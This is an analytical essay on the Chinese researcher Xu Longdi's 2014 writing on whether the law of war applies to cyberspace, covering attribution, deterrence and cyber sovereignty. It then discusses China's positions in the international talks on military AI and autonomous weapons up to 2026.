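# Xu Longdi on cyberspace rules, military AI and arms control

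## Xu Longdi's career and the international talks behind the writing

Xu Longdi (徐龙第) is a Chinese researcher in international relations who writes about rules for cyberspace. In 2014 Xu worked at the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), the Beijing think tank of China's foreign ministry. That summer Xu published two texts in English, an article on whether the law of war applies to cyberattacks and a book chapter on China's internet policy. By then, governments had been arguing about law in cyberspace at the United Nations for about a decade. In the same year they began separate talks in Geneva about weapons that choose their own targets, which brought artificial intelligence into arms control.

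### Xu's post and the institute

The author note at the end of the Chinese version of Xu's article, *战争法在网络空间的适用性*, lists Xu as an associate research fellow (副研究员) in the institute's department of European studies. The rank is one step below full research fellow and roughly equivalent to associate professor. Both of the 2014 texts are about cyberspace, although the department suggests a regional specialist. The British government, which published the article, used the same title for Xu, as did a UN list of participants from the same month. These records are all more than twelve years old, and Xu may well hold a different post now.

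The UN list comes from a workshop in Beijing on 5 and 6 June 2014, run by China's foreign ministry, a Chinese arms control association and the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD). UNRCPD's summary report, *International Workshop on Information and Cyber Security* (2014), records 74 senior officials from 25 states, and academics, companies and civil society were also represented. Xu, a mid-ranking researcher, spoke in the fourth session, on cooperation between national bodies, to an audience that included diplomats who negotiate these questions. He appeared alongside a Thai official, the head of an American technology trade office and an engineer from the Chinese team that responds to network attacks. Of the five Chinese speakers in the working sessions, only Xu and Yang Mingjie, vice president of another Beijing institute, came from foreign-policy think tanks.

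People move between CIIS and the diplomatic service. Xu Bu, a former CIIS president, had been deputy head of the foreign ministry's policy planning department and had served in the embassy in Canada (Peking University's IISS, *XU Bu*, 2024). Su Ge, an earlier president, joined the institute in 2000 and later became ambassador to Suriname and then to Iceland, according to the World Economic Forum's profile. Researchers also take diplomatic posts. Li Ziguo spent three years at the embassy in Moscow early in a career at CIIS (Shandong University, *Li Ziguo*, 2025). CIIS also works with foreigners who want to talk to Chinese experts. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, runs a programme of EU–China exchanges with CIIS's cooperation (European Policy Centre, 2024).

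Working at CIIS does not make a researcher a government spokesperson. At the 2014 workshop, Li Baodong, a vice foreign minister, gave the keynote, and Fu Cong, the ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, set out China's position on rules and norms. The programme lists Xu under the institute's name. Chinese scholars do sometimes present official positions abroad, and some say so openly. Tsinghua University's CISS reports in *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* that its deputy director, Xiao Qian, drew on policy documents and official positions to explain China's understanding of key terms in military AI. Xu's article is not labelled as a statement of official positions, and he spends most of it weighing other people's views.

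Still, Xu's article clearly overlaps with the ministry's position. Both Li's keynote and Xu's article explain cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state has authority over the internet infrastructure, activity and content within its territory. Li's version gave states jurisdiction over infrastructure and activities at home and the right to make internet policy to suit national conditions, and banned them from using the internet to interfere in other countries' affairs. Xu's definition includes the first two in nearly the same terms but leaves out the ban. The ministry's think tank was probably comfortable with what Xu published, but a particular sentence can be treated as Chinese policy only if the government has said it too.

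### The texts of 2014

The British government put Xu's *The Applicability of the Laws of War to Cyberspace* (2014) online in English and Chinese on 19 June 2014, under the UK-China Strategic Communication Initiative. The initiative was meant to get officials and academics in the two countries talking about foreign and security issues. Both versions are free to read in full. The Chinese version credits a responsible editor, Zhang Kai, as Chinese journals usually do, so the article may have reached readers in China first.

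The article was probably not new when it appeared. The latest events that Xu dates correctly are from September 2012: a speech by Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, and the release of the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber warfare law by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre had invited. The article never mentions the UN agreement of June 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, which would have been hard to leave out of a survey of that debate, so Xu most likely wrote it before the agreement. If so, Xu was arguing that the law of war can apply to cyberspace before the Chinese government had formally accepted that existing international law applies there.

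The Chinese text is more reliable than the English version. The English dates a UN declaration on the information society to December 2012, while the Chinese gives the correct year, 2003. In its account of proportionality, the rule that limits incidental harm, the English refers to "direct or indirect" military advantage. Xu's Chinese has 直接、具体, "direct and concrete", which is the standard legal test and a stricter one. The English also says there is a "greater need" to discuss applying existing law than to write new rules for cyber warfare, while the Chinese lists the two tasks without ranking them. This difference matters because the question divided China and the United States.

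Xu's book chapter, "China's Internet Development and Cybersecurity – Policies and Practices", followed in July 2014. It opens *Chinese Cybersecurity and Defense*, a collection edited by Daniel Ventre, a researcher at France's national research centre. Ventre wanted differing perspectives on a country that many governments blamed for insecurity online. Xu's chapter comes before one by Dean Cheng on how the Chinese military thinks about information warfare, and other chapters give views of China from India, Singapore and Mongolia. Xu's chapter was intended for foreign specialists, as the article was, at least in part.

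### The terms of the argument

*Jus ad bellum* is the half of the law of war that governs when a state may use force. Open Casebook's *Chapter 5*, a set of readings for law students, says that *jus ad bellum* also determines what counts as war for that purpose, and warns that the laws of war assume physical action and apply poorly to computers. The main rules are in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. Neither article defines "force" or "armed attack" for an operation that damages only data.

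*Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war fight, whoever started it. Most of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. Two of its principles come up constantly in the cyber debate. Distinction (called "differentiation" in the English version of Xu's article) requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The older law of neutrality, which protects states that stay out of a war, also matters because an attack can pass through computers in a neutral country.

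Xu uses these terms more loosely than a lawyer would. The article equates "the laws of war" with humanitarian law and treats the Charter's rules as separate, but then discusses self-defence, and even sovereignty, under the heading of the basic principles of the laws of war. So Xu's claim that the laws of war apply to cyberspace is broader than the same claim would be in a legal brief.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, such as not damaging each other's power grids in peacetime. It is weaker than a law because it need not be binding. A state that breaks a norm can expect protests and perhaps sanctions, but the norm alone gives the victim no legal claim.

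Deterrence means preventing an attack, either by threatening retaliation or by making the attack unlikely to succeed. Retaliation depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack. Good defences work even when the attacker is unknown. Strategic stability, an idea from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Two countries that could each absorb a first strike and still hit back have little reason to fire early. But if one fears that malicious code could cut its leaders off from their missiles, it has a reason to fire before that happens.

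### The talks on cyberspace

For years the UN's main tool in this field was the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, a small panel from selected countries that works by consensus. A GGE can recommend norms and state a common reading of the law in a report to the General Assembly, but it cannot bind any government.

The June 2013 report was the breakthrough, because in it the experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, dates China's official acceptance of this to the same year. Earlier Chinese statements had stressed how hard it would be to adapt the existing rules and had promoted a code of conduct instead. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had sent a draft code to the UN in September 2011. The experts left room for both approaches in the 2013 report, asking for further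 study of how the law applies and writing that "additional norms could be developed over time".

A year later, at the Beijing workshop where Xu spoke, the disagreement had shifted to the law of armed conflict. UNRCPD recorded that some delegates thought this law applied automatically once international law did. Others warned that rushing to that conclusion could undermine the aim of keeping cyberspace peaceful. This worry has some logic, since rules for fighting in a place can look like permission to fight there. Delegates also disagreed about the code of conduct. Some found it a helpful start, while one objected that its idea of "information security" amounted to state censorship.

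The next GGE, in 2014 and 2015, went a little further by mentioning distinction and other humanitarian principles in its report. *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, an article on Chinese views of the subject, calls this a glimmer of hope but says states had still reached no consensus on whether humanitarian law applies in cyberspace.

The General Assembly later opened the talks to every member state by creating an open-ended working group, which also decided by consensus. China liked the wider format. In a statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of national cyber policies, it backed the group's work and complained of "ideologically exclusive small circles" elsewhere. In 2026 the UN replaced these temporary bodies with a permanent forum for negotiation, the Global Mechanism. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs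 Wang Lei*, Wang (2026) welcomed it as a landmark after nearly 30 years of UN work on the subject. Agreements reached there are politically rather than legally binding unless states choose to write a treaty.

### The talks on military AI

States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts particular kinds of arms through separate protocols, and states can add new ones. In 1995 they added one banning lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely. CCW members first discussed lethal autonomous weapons, those that select and attack human targets without further human action, at an informal meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Since 2017 they have had a formal expert body on the subject. It too is called a Group of Governmental Experts, but it is open to every party to the convention.

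The CCW can produce binding law, which the cyber GGEs could not. But its members work by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. States also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and a ban with a narrow enough definition could prohibit almost nothing.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. Companies and researchers attend along with governments. The agenda covers far more than weapons, and includes software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to a commander, even if a human fires every shot. A summit can issue a declaration, which each government is free to endorse or ignore, but it cannot make law.

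## Xu's writing on rules, law and deterrence in cyberspace

### The chapter on China's internet policy

In his chapter "China's Internet Development and Cybersecurity – Policies and Practices", Xu says he aims to reduce foreign doubts about China's internet policies, which he blames partly on "misunderstanding, prejudice, lack of knowledge, and even ignorance". At the time he ran a CIIS programme called "International Norms and Cyber Security", according to the author notes in Ventre's collection. The collection grew out of a conference in Paris on 1 July 2013, but Xu must have revised the chapter afterwards, because it uses statistics from January 2014.

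Xu presents China as a latecomer. Chinese computer specialists lobbied for access at international conferences in 1992 and 1993, and China formally joined the internet on 20 April 1994 through a single 64-kilobit line in Beijing. By the end of 2013 it had 618 million users, or 45.8% of the population. Xu admits that access was uneven, with 40% of people in eastern China online in 2009, against 21.5% in the west. He gives the government much of the credit for the growth. It drew up a series of plans from 1993 onwards, and in most of them it treated the internet as a way to modernise the economy. Xu puts investment in infrastructure between 1997 and 2009 at 4.3 trillion yuan.

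In the introduction, Xu also calls China "one of the major victims of cyber-attacks", but gives no figures or incidents there to support the claim. Foreign readers needed that evidence because many of their governments were accusing China of attacking them. The claim is still plausible, since a country with 618 million internet users offers criminals plenty of targets. But a state can be both a victim and an attacker, so the claim does little to answer the accusation.

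On legislation, Xu says that China manages the internet "in line with law", and one heading in Ventre's table of contents reads "Guaranteeing the free and secure flow of information in cyberspace". This is close to the language of the government's 2010 white paper. The part on diplomacy covers policy dialogues, regional and technical cooperation, joint work against cybercrime, the foreign ministry's new cyber office and "Track II" diplomacy. Track II diplomacy consists of unofficial talks among scholars and former officials, the kind of work a think tank like CIIS does.

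Xu discusses the internet's importance to China, the country's goals, the threats and the available means under the heading "A cybersecurity strategy in the making?". The question was fair in 2014, since China did not publish its first national cyberspace security strategy until December 2016.

### Whether cyber war exists

The article on the law of war is more searching. Xu begins by asking whether cyber war exists and finds two camps. The first includes John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, who announced in 1993 that cyber war was coming. Xu also places Leon Panetta in this camp because, as CIA director, he warned in 2011 that the next Pearl Harbor might be a cyberattack.

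Thomas Rid of King's College London leads the other camp. He takes three conditions from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz: an act of war must be potentially lethal, it must be a means to an end, and the end must be political. Rid argues that no cyberattack has met all three, and that political cyberattacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion.

Xu does not formally take a side, but most of his analysis is close to Rid's. He divides attackers into individuals, groups and states, considers six pairings, and finds that only an attack by one state on another can readily count as war. An attack by an individual or group qualifies if a state authorised or instructed it. He then reviews the possible consequences, from stolen data to wrecked infrastructure. He writes that all of them except human casualties had already happened, and that it was very hard to call any of them cyber war.

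Xu reports that the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, ruined about a fifth of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. He calls it the start of "a new phase of cyber warfare", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. His practical advice is still consistent. He says governments should consider the attacker, victim, purpose and consequences together, and should not label every attack an act of war.

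### Existing law or a new treaty

Xu describes two ways to regulate cyber war. States can write new rules, as China and Russia proposed in their 2011 draft code of conduct, or adapt existing law, as the United States and NATO preferred. He views the code more favourably. To show its "universal significance", he quotes the American sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who said that a reader unaware of its origin would think Western countries had written 95% of it. This is weak evidence, because the dispute was about the remaining 5%, which asked states to curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Western governments thought this would permit censorship, an objection Xu does not mention.

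Xu is cooler, though still polite, about the *Tallinn Manual*. He says it took three years to produce, describes its 95 rules, each with a commentary, and calls it extremely comprehensive. He also notes that NATO did not adopt it as its official view. The Chinese version of his account is a little sharper than the English. It mentions that the experts came from NATO countries, which the English omits. It also describes NATO as having gone "quite far ahead" (相当超前) in regulating cyber war while people still disagreed about whether cyber war existed. The English version uses "taken a lead" instead, which sounds like praise.

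Some Chinese military writers have been much harsher about the manual than Xu. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* reports that they saw it as a sign of hostile intent and suspected the West of using such rules to secure American "cyber hegemony". Xu makes no such accusation and even uses the manual to support his own account of sovereignty.

Xu argues that the law of war should apply in cyberspace because of its purpose, which is to protect people who are not fighting, or no longer fighting, and to limit weapons and tactics. Civilians need that protection whether the weapon is a bomb or code. He accepts that the details are difficult but argues that this is no reason to do nothing, and that states should not have to live through a terrible war before they write the rules for it.

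Xu sees a consensus forming that humanitarian law applies in two situations, the outbreak of war and heavy loss of life, and he ends the article by asking how many casualties would count as heavy. But the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in a Chinese-language paper, *国际人道法何时适用于信息和通信技术的使用？*, that the law applies whenever an armed conflict exists in fact. No one has to declare war, so Xu's worry that a declaration would spoil the surprise on which cyberattacks depend is not an obstacle to applying the law.

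The Red Cross also treats whether an armed conflict exists and whether a state has breached the UN Charter's ban on force as separate legal questions. Xu combines them when he looks for a single threshold for "cyber war".

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has raised almost the same difficulties as Xu: how a state can respect distinction and proportionality in cyberspace, what counts as force or an armed attack, and how a victim can trace the source precisely enough to defend itself. But the ministry describes the dispute as a choice between "embracing war or peace in cyberspace", and its priority is to stop powerful states from using self-defence as a pretext to attack others. Xu insists that the difficulties "in no way" mean international law cannot apply, which puts him closer to the Western position on this point than the ministry is.

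The Western case is also less rigid than Xu's summary of it, in which existing law is enough and "there is no need for new legislation". In *A Note on the Laws of War in Cyberspace* (2010), James Lewis, an American specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguished whether existing law can apply from whether it is adequate. He said that it can apply, but thought that terms such as "force" and "combatants" might need new definitions.

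The Wuhan University lawyer Huang Zhixiong reaches a similar conclusion from a Chinese perspective. In *国际法在网络空间的适用*, Huang wants states to apply existing law with balance and some caution, but also considers new rules increasingly important. The choice between old law and new law is therefore partly a false one. The real disagreement among governments is over which rules to apply first and whose freedom of action those rules would limit.

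### Cyber sovereignty

Xu writes that countries should, in theory, reach consensus on sovereignty in cyberspace fairly readily, though they might interpret it differently in practice. He finds support in UN documents, the *Tallinn Manual* and a 2012 speech by Harold Koh of the US State Department. The manual's experts held that each state has authority over the infrastructure and online activity on its territory, though no state owns cyberspace as such.

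Koh's point was narrower than Xu's. He argued that a state planning an operation in cyberspace must consider other countries' sovereignty, because the effects can cross borders. This limits what a state does abroad. Xu's principle also gives a government the right to set internet policy at home, and the argument over censorship arises from that right.

Later Chinese definitions went further than Xu's, which does not mention information separately. In 2019 two Chinese research institutes and Wuhan University published *网络主权*, which defines cyber sovereignty as supreme authority over a country's online actors, conduct, facilities, information and governance. The text also gives each state the right to choose its own model of internet management without outside interference. Western governments can accept authority over cables and servers without accepting all of these claims.

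### A power grid that serves a base and a hospital

Xu names power stations among the targets of cyberattacks but does not apply the legal tests to a specific case. In a hypothetical example that is not Xu's, State A plants malware in the control system of a regional power grid in State B and shuts the grid down. The grid supplies an air-defence base and a hospital.

Suppose first that the two states are not yet fighting. B's lawyers must decide whether A has used force under Article 2(4). The *Tallinn Manual* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. If the malware burns out transformers, the damage resembles bombing, and most lawyers would probably call it force. If it only opens circuit breakers, and engineers close them six hours later, lawyers would disagree about whether it was force.

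Xu wants a high threshold for treating malicious online activity as an act of war. Most of it is crime or spying, he argues, and a low threshold would swamp governments with supposed acts of war. Wang Meili and Chen Yu, two Chinese lawyers, express a similar worry in *论网络空间中的禁止使用武力原则*, complaining that most Western scholars concentrate on widening the right to resort to force.

Xu's threshold for cyber war may be too high. He doubts that an attack without casualties amounts to cyber war, and he would also separate direct deaths from indirect ones. A patient who dies because a ventilator lost power is arguably an indirect casualty, so on a strict reading even a deadly blackout might not count.

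In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are "armed attacks", which trigger the right of self-defence. B may therefore have suffered an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction. Xu asks whether a victim could retaliate with conventional weapons but does not answer the question.

If A and B are already at war, the grid is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It must make an effective contribution to military action, and disabling it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, which cites Xu's article, applies both conditions to objects used by both civilians and the military.

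A grid that powers the base's radar meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what A gains from a blackout. If the base has its own generators and two weeks of fuel, A gains almost nothing and is not allowed to attack the grid. If the radar loses power just as A's aircraft cross the border, the advantage is definite, and the hospital's presence on the same network does not change the grid's status.

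Xu writes that, in principle, attacks should be directed only at military networks. Read literally, this rule would protect every grid that soldiers and civilians share. But he adds that most internet infrastructure serves both groups and that nobody can fully separate the two.

A's commander must judge proportionality before attacking, and that includes the effect on the hospital. A six-hour blackout that blinds the radar may be proportionate if the hospital has a day of backup power. Burning out the transformers would bring much the same advantage that night but could leave the region without electricity for months, so it would probably be disproportionate. If the malware can cut power to the base alone, A should do that.

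Xu thinks an attacker can aim precisely and estimate the benefit, but can hardly contain the side effects, because they spread through the economy and society. In *国际人道法对网络战的可适用性及其适用* (2019), the Red Cross lawyers Dörmann, Gisel and Rodenhäuser single out attacks on electricity, water and medical services as a danger to civilians. They argue that existing law covers such operations but that states still need to clarify how.

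Finally, B must establish who is responsible. Investigators may trace the commands to a server in State C, which is neutral and unaware that the server is being used. Xu warns that a neutral country can become the scapegoat in this way while the real attacker escapes. Even if B identifies the hackers, it must still connect them to A's government. Under the general law of state responsibility, A is responsible for its own armed forces and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not for sympathisers who act on their own.

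### Attribution, deterrence and arms control

Xu argues in his article that cyberattacks are anonymous, sudden and extremely difficult to trace. This counts against deterrence by retaliation, though Xu never uses the Chinese word for deterrence, 威慑, in the article. He also notes that people often regard cyberattacks as weapons of the weak. A weak attacker may have few networks of its own to lose, which makes retaliation in kind less frightening. Xu proposes no arms control agreement.

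Most Chinese analysts seem to have shared these doubts. In *An Expansive, and Dangerous, Chinese View on Cyber Deterrence*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations found that they tended to discount deterrence because attribution is hard, attackers include non-state groups and the effects of a retaliatory cyberattack are uncertain. EU Cyber Direct's *The Curious Absence of Chinese Cyber Deterrence* offers a more political explanation. It argues that China is too vulnerable to convince attackers that they will fail, and that threatening punishment could backfire. It says China would benefit more from an international convention that ruled out severe attacks without banning espionage.

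The absence is only partial. In *The Chinese Approach to the Concept of Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Dragan Trailović describes cyber deterrence as part of China's broader "integrated strategic deterrence."

Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue against the sceptics in *网络空间的攻防平衡与网络威慑的构建* (2018). They write that the sceptics do not clearly distinguish minor incidents from major attacks. An attacker who plans a large operation cannot be sure how it will turn out, and the victim has a reasonable chance of working out who did it. Shen and Jiang conclude that the problems of whom to retaliate against, when and how are largely solvable. They want the great powers to build active deterrence as a route to strategic stability.

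Xu would agree with Shen and Jiang about separating minor incidents from major ones. They disagree about attribution, and the record since 2014 supports Shen and Jiang, at least for large attacks. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so investigators could evidently trace an attack on a power grid to named people. But the charges came almost five years after the first blackout, and a government that wants to deter an attack needs to be able to respond much sooner. Xu's caution is also more convincing for the crime and spying that make up most hostile activity, where few governments would risk a serious confrontation even if they knew the culprit.

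Xu counts "the limitation of cyber weapons" among the aims of applying the law of war, but does not explain which weapons he means or how anyone would check. Satellites can count missile silos but not malware, which a government can copy at no cost and store on any laptop. Attackers and defenders also use many of the same tools, such as programs that find weaknesses in a network. Inspections would be awkward because outsiders who had seen a piece of malware could repair the flaw that it exploits. Xu discusses dual use in terms of networks that soldiers and civilians share, and does not address the harder problem of dual-use tools. The code of conduct that he favours asked states not to spread "information weapons" but provided no inspections.

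Du Yanyun, a lecturer at China's National University of Defense Technology, was pessimistic about any such agreement between the United States and Russia. In *美俄在网络军备控制上的共识与分歧* (2016), Du argued that the two governments tacitly agreed that the military attraction of cyber operations outweighed the need to limit them. In Du's view, better inspection technology would not change this.

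## Military AI, autonomous weapons and China's position in the talks

Searches for Xu's name found no article, interview or conference remark about artificial intelligence. The searches also returned none of CIIS's own web pages, so he may still have written on the subject. The Chinese government has said a good deal about military AI, and its statements touch on several problems Xu raised about cyberspace in 2014, but they are not evidence of his views.

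### China's proposals since 2021

On 13 December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), then at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), writes in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* that NATO defence ministers had adopted their first AI strategy that October and a Pentagon unit had published guidelines on responsible AI in November.

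In the position paper, China urged states, especially major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It feared that rivals would miscalculate, lose trust in each other and let conflicts escalate, and it wanted people to keep control of weapons. It did not propose inspections or list any systems that it would give up.

The government returned to the subject on 27 November 2025 in a white paper on arms control. Jiang (2026) writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that it was the first to devote a chapter to new fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang, who wrote the 2018 defence of cyber deterrence with Shen Yi, expects China to become more active on arms control in these fields. Jiang also reports that Chinese strategists worry about new technologies becoming entangled. For example, a cyberattack on a satellite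 that carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear warnings could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

Chinese officials have made similar points in 2026, sometimes openly criticising the United States. In March a reporter asked defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin about the American military's heavy use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies weakens ethical restraint and accountability in war. China's defence ministry (2026) published the remarks as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

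Fu Cong, who explained China's position on cyber norms at Xu's 2014 workshop, is now China's ambassador to the UN. In September he told the Security Council that states should avoid strategic misjudgment and arms races, and that humans must always make the final decision (Xinhua, 2026, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*). He also opposed using such weapons to attack indiscriminately or to target civilians deliberately, both of which existing law already forbids.

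### The autonomous weapons China calls unacceptable

China was more specific in a working paper for the CCW's expert group in July 2022, which CISS cites in a glossary of military AI terms. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
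- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time and must use it in line with humanitarian law.

A weapon probably needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, although China did not say so outright. If one were enough, the first would make even a rifle unacceptable. China also described the list as open-ended, but if a weapon must have every characteristic, adding more would narrow the category.

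China's unacceptable category leaves out some weapons that many people would call autonomous. One example is an armed drone that circles over a front line for two hours, searches for tanks with a camera and onboard software, and dives on the first one it finds. No human approves the target, but a soldier watches the video and can recall the drone until it dives. The drone is lethal, but it falls outside the category because the soldier can stop it, it attacks only what its software identifies as a tank, and that software does not change in flight. It is probably acceptable if its operators follow humanitarian law.

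If the enemy jams the radio link, the soldier can no longer recall the drone, and no human controls it for the rest of the flight. The drone still attacks only tanks and does not learn, so it would still not meet China's definition of an unacceptable weapon. But it would no longer be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. Many real weapons could fall into this gap between China's two categories, because jamming is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy.

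Critics object that China's ban is so narrow that it prohibits almost nothing, and a government could sign it and still build the autonomous weapons it had planned. No sensible commander wants a weapon that attacks everyone, including the commander's own troops, and that nobody can switch off. Such a weapon would already be illegal. Xu notes in his 2014 article that the law of war forbids means of fighting that make it impossible to tell combatants from civilians.

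The findings in *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) fit this criticism, although the paper does not make it directly. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson studied official, military and academic writing in China and found that China uses ambiguity strategically, which lets it cooperate abroad while protecting its own security. A definition that sounds strict but rules out little would serve both aims.

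China's defenders can reply that the CCW works by consensus, and that a narrow ban every major power accepts is more useful than a broad one they all ignore. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for a narrow ban. A broad definition could also cover the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and no navy will give those up.

The protocol on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it banned weapons that armies had already prototyped and might well have used. China's five characteristics, by contrast, describe a weapon that hardly anyone is trying to build. The critics therefore have the stronger argument, unless states also agree on strict rules for the weapons that a ban would not cover.

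### Strategic stability and technology competition

Much of the Chinese writing focuses less on individual weapons than on how AI might push two nuclear powers into a war that neither wants. One danger is that leaders will have less time to decide. A president with two minutes to read a computer's recommendation, for example, will probably accept it. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) reports that panelists at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, said in September that AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and armed forces have to make decisions.

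The recommendation may also be wrong. Xie Siqiang (2026) of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgment and that an out-of-control autonomous system could escalate a conflict. Warning software is trained on data from thousands of military exercises and almost no real surprise attacks, so it might well misclassify a large, unusual exercise as an attack.

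Secrecy leads to arms racing because a country can count its rival's missiles but cannot see how good the rival's targeting software is. If it fears that the software can find its hidden launchers, it has reason to build more of them or to fire early in a crisis, even if the software does not work. Ding and Jiang (2025) blame Washington in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, saying it has extended AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its superiority. But the same fear arises whichever side moves first, and Zhu's 2021 paper included China among the countries whose militaries were reportedly investing more in AI.

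In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks this as the most significant result of otherwise modest talks. The agreement covers the most frightening case, but a leader can formally make the decision while relying on software for nearly everything they know about an attack.

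Fu also told the Security Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards, leave systems incompatible and endanger global security. This is partly plausible, since countries with different standards will find it harder to compare tests or warn each other about faults. But incompatible systems can also stop a fault from spreading. Fu's argument is easier to understand as an economic complaint from a country that faces American export controls. The right he claims also does not follow from cyber sovereignty as Xu defined it, which covers infrastructure, people and policy at home and does not oblige other countries to sell chips.

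### The talks in 2026

At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed 20 principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Neither China nor the United States signed. China had endorsed the call to action at the first summit in 2023 but not the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024.

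The content can hardly be the whole reason, because Chinese officials ask for human control in nearly every statement on the subject. China may prefer talks it can shape more easily. Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and the UN's consensus bodies give China a veto that REAIM does not.

The UN's talks have moved slowly. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that states had been debating autonomous weapons under the CCW for 12 years when Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, spoke at Tsinghua in July. Geiss said that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term and that governments and industry should turn to pragmatic dialogue. The United States and Russia both resist binding rules.

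Any treaty would have to define human control, but states have argued for years about how much control people need and what form it should take. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (2023), Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su describe a split between a group of developed countries led by the United States and a coalition of thirteen developing countries. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson add that in China the term implies control led by the Communist Party, which concerns who commands the army rather than how long a soldier must have to cancel a strike.

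Xi Jinping and Donald Trump also agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI between China and the United States when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September, as they prepared for another summit, the two governments still disagreed on how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, Chu reported.

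If governments made a general promise of human control without defining it precisely, each could decide for itself what it had promised. A soldier who watches a drone's video has some control over the drone, and the officer who launched it two hours earlier arguably had some too.

### Xu's cyberspace argument applied to AI

Xu did not write his 2014 article with AI in mind, and the comparison here is not his. Of his arguments, the one for making rules early applies best to military AI. He doubted that cyber war had ever happened, but armed forces already use AI in combat. This makes the case for rules stronger than it was for cyber war, though it is too late to make them before the first use.

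Xu worried about distinction in cyberspace because soldiers and civilians share the same networks, so even a perfectly informed attacker could not separate them. With drones, the targets are separate objects, such as a tank and a tractor, but the software may confuse them. Engineers can reduce that error by testing, which they cannot do for a shared power grid. However, tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, and an enemy will try to create others.

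Proportionality also poses a different problem here than in cyberattacks, whose side effects worried Xu. The blast from a small warhead is much easier to predict than those effects, but the commander cannot know at launch who will be standing near the tank two hours later. If a column of refugees has reached the road by then, either the soldier watching the video or the software must detect them, and software that only looks for tanks will not detect refugees.

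Attribution is usually easier, since a drone leaves wreckage and has to take off from somewhere, but intent is harder to establish. Xu wanted governments to weigh purpose, among other factors, before they call an incident an act of war. If a drone misidentifies a target and strikes across a border, the state whose armed forces launched it is still legally responsible, even though nobody intended that strike. The victim may conclude that the attack was deliberate, and the state responsible has no easy way to prove otherwise.

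Xu's high threshold for cyber war would not help much in that case. It depends heavily on whether people die, and a drone strike kills people directly, so even an accidental strike could meet it. His threshold is more useful where AI speeds up hacking. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in July 2026 that AI was lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and for conflict between countries. The ministry meant that attacks were becoming easier to launch, whereas Xu was writing about when a victim should treat an attack as war. If attacks do become easier and more frequent, governments have more reason to follow his advice and not treat each one as an act of war.

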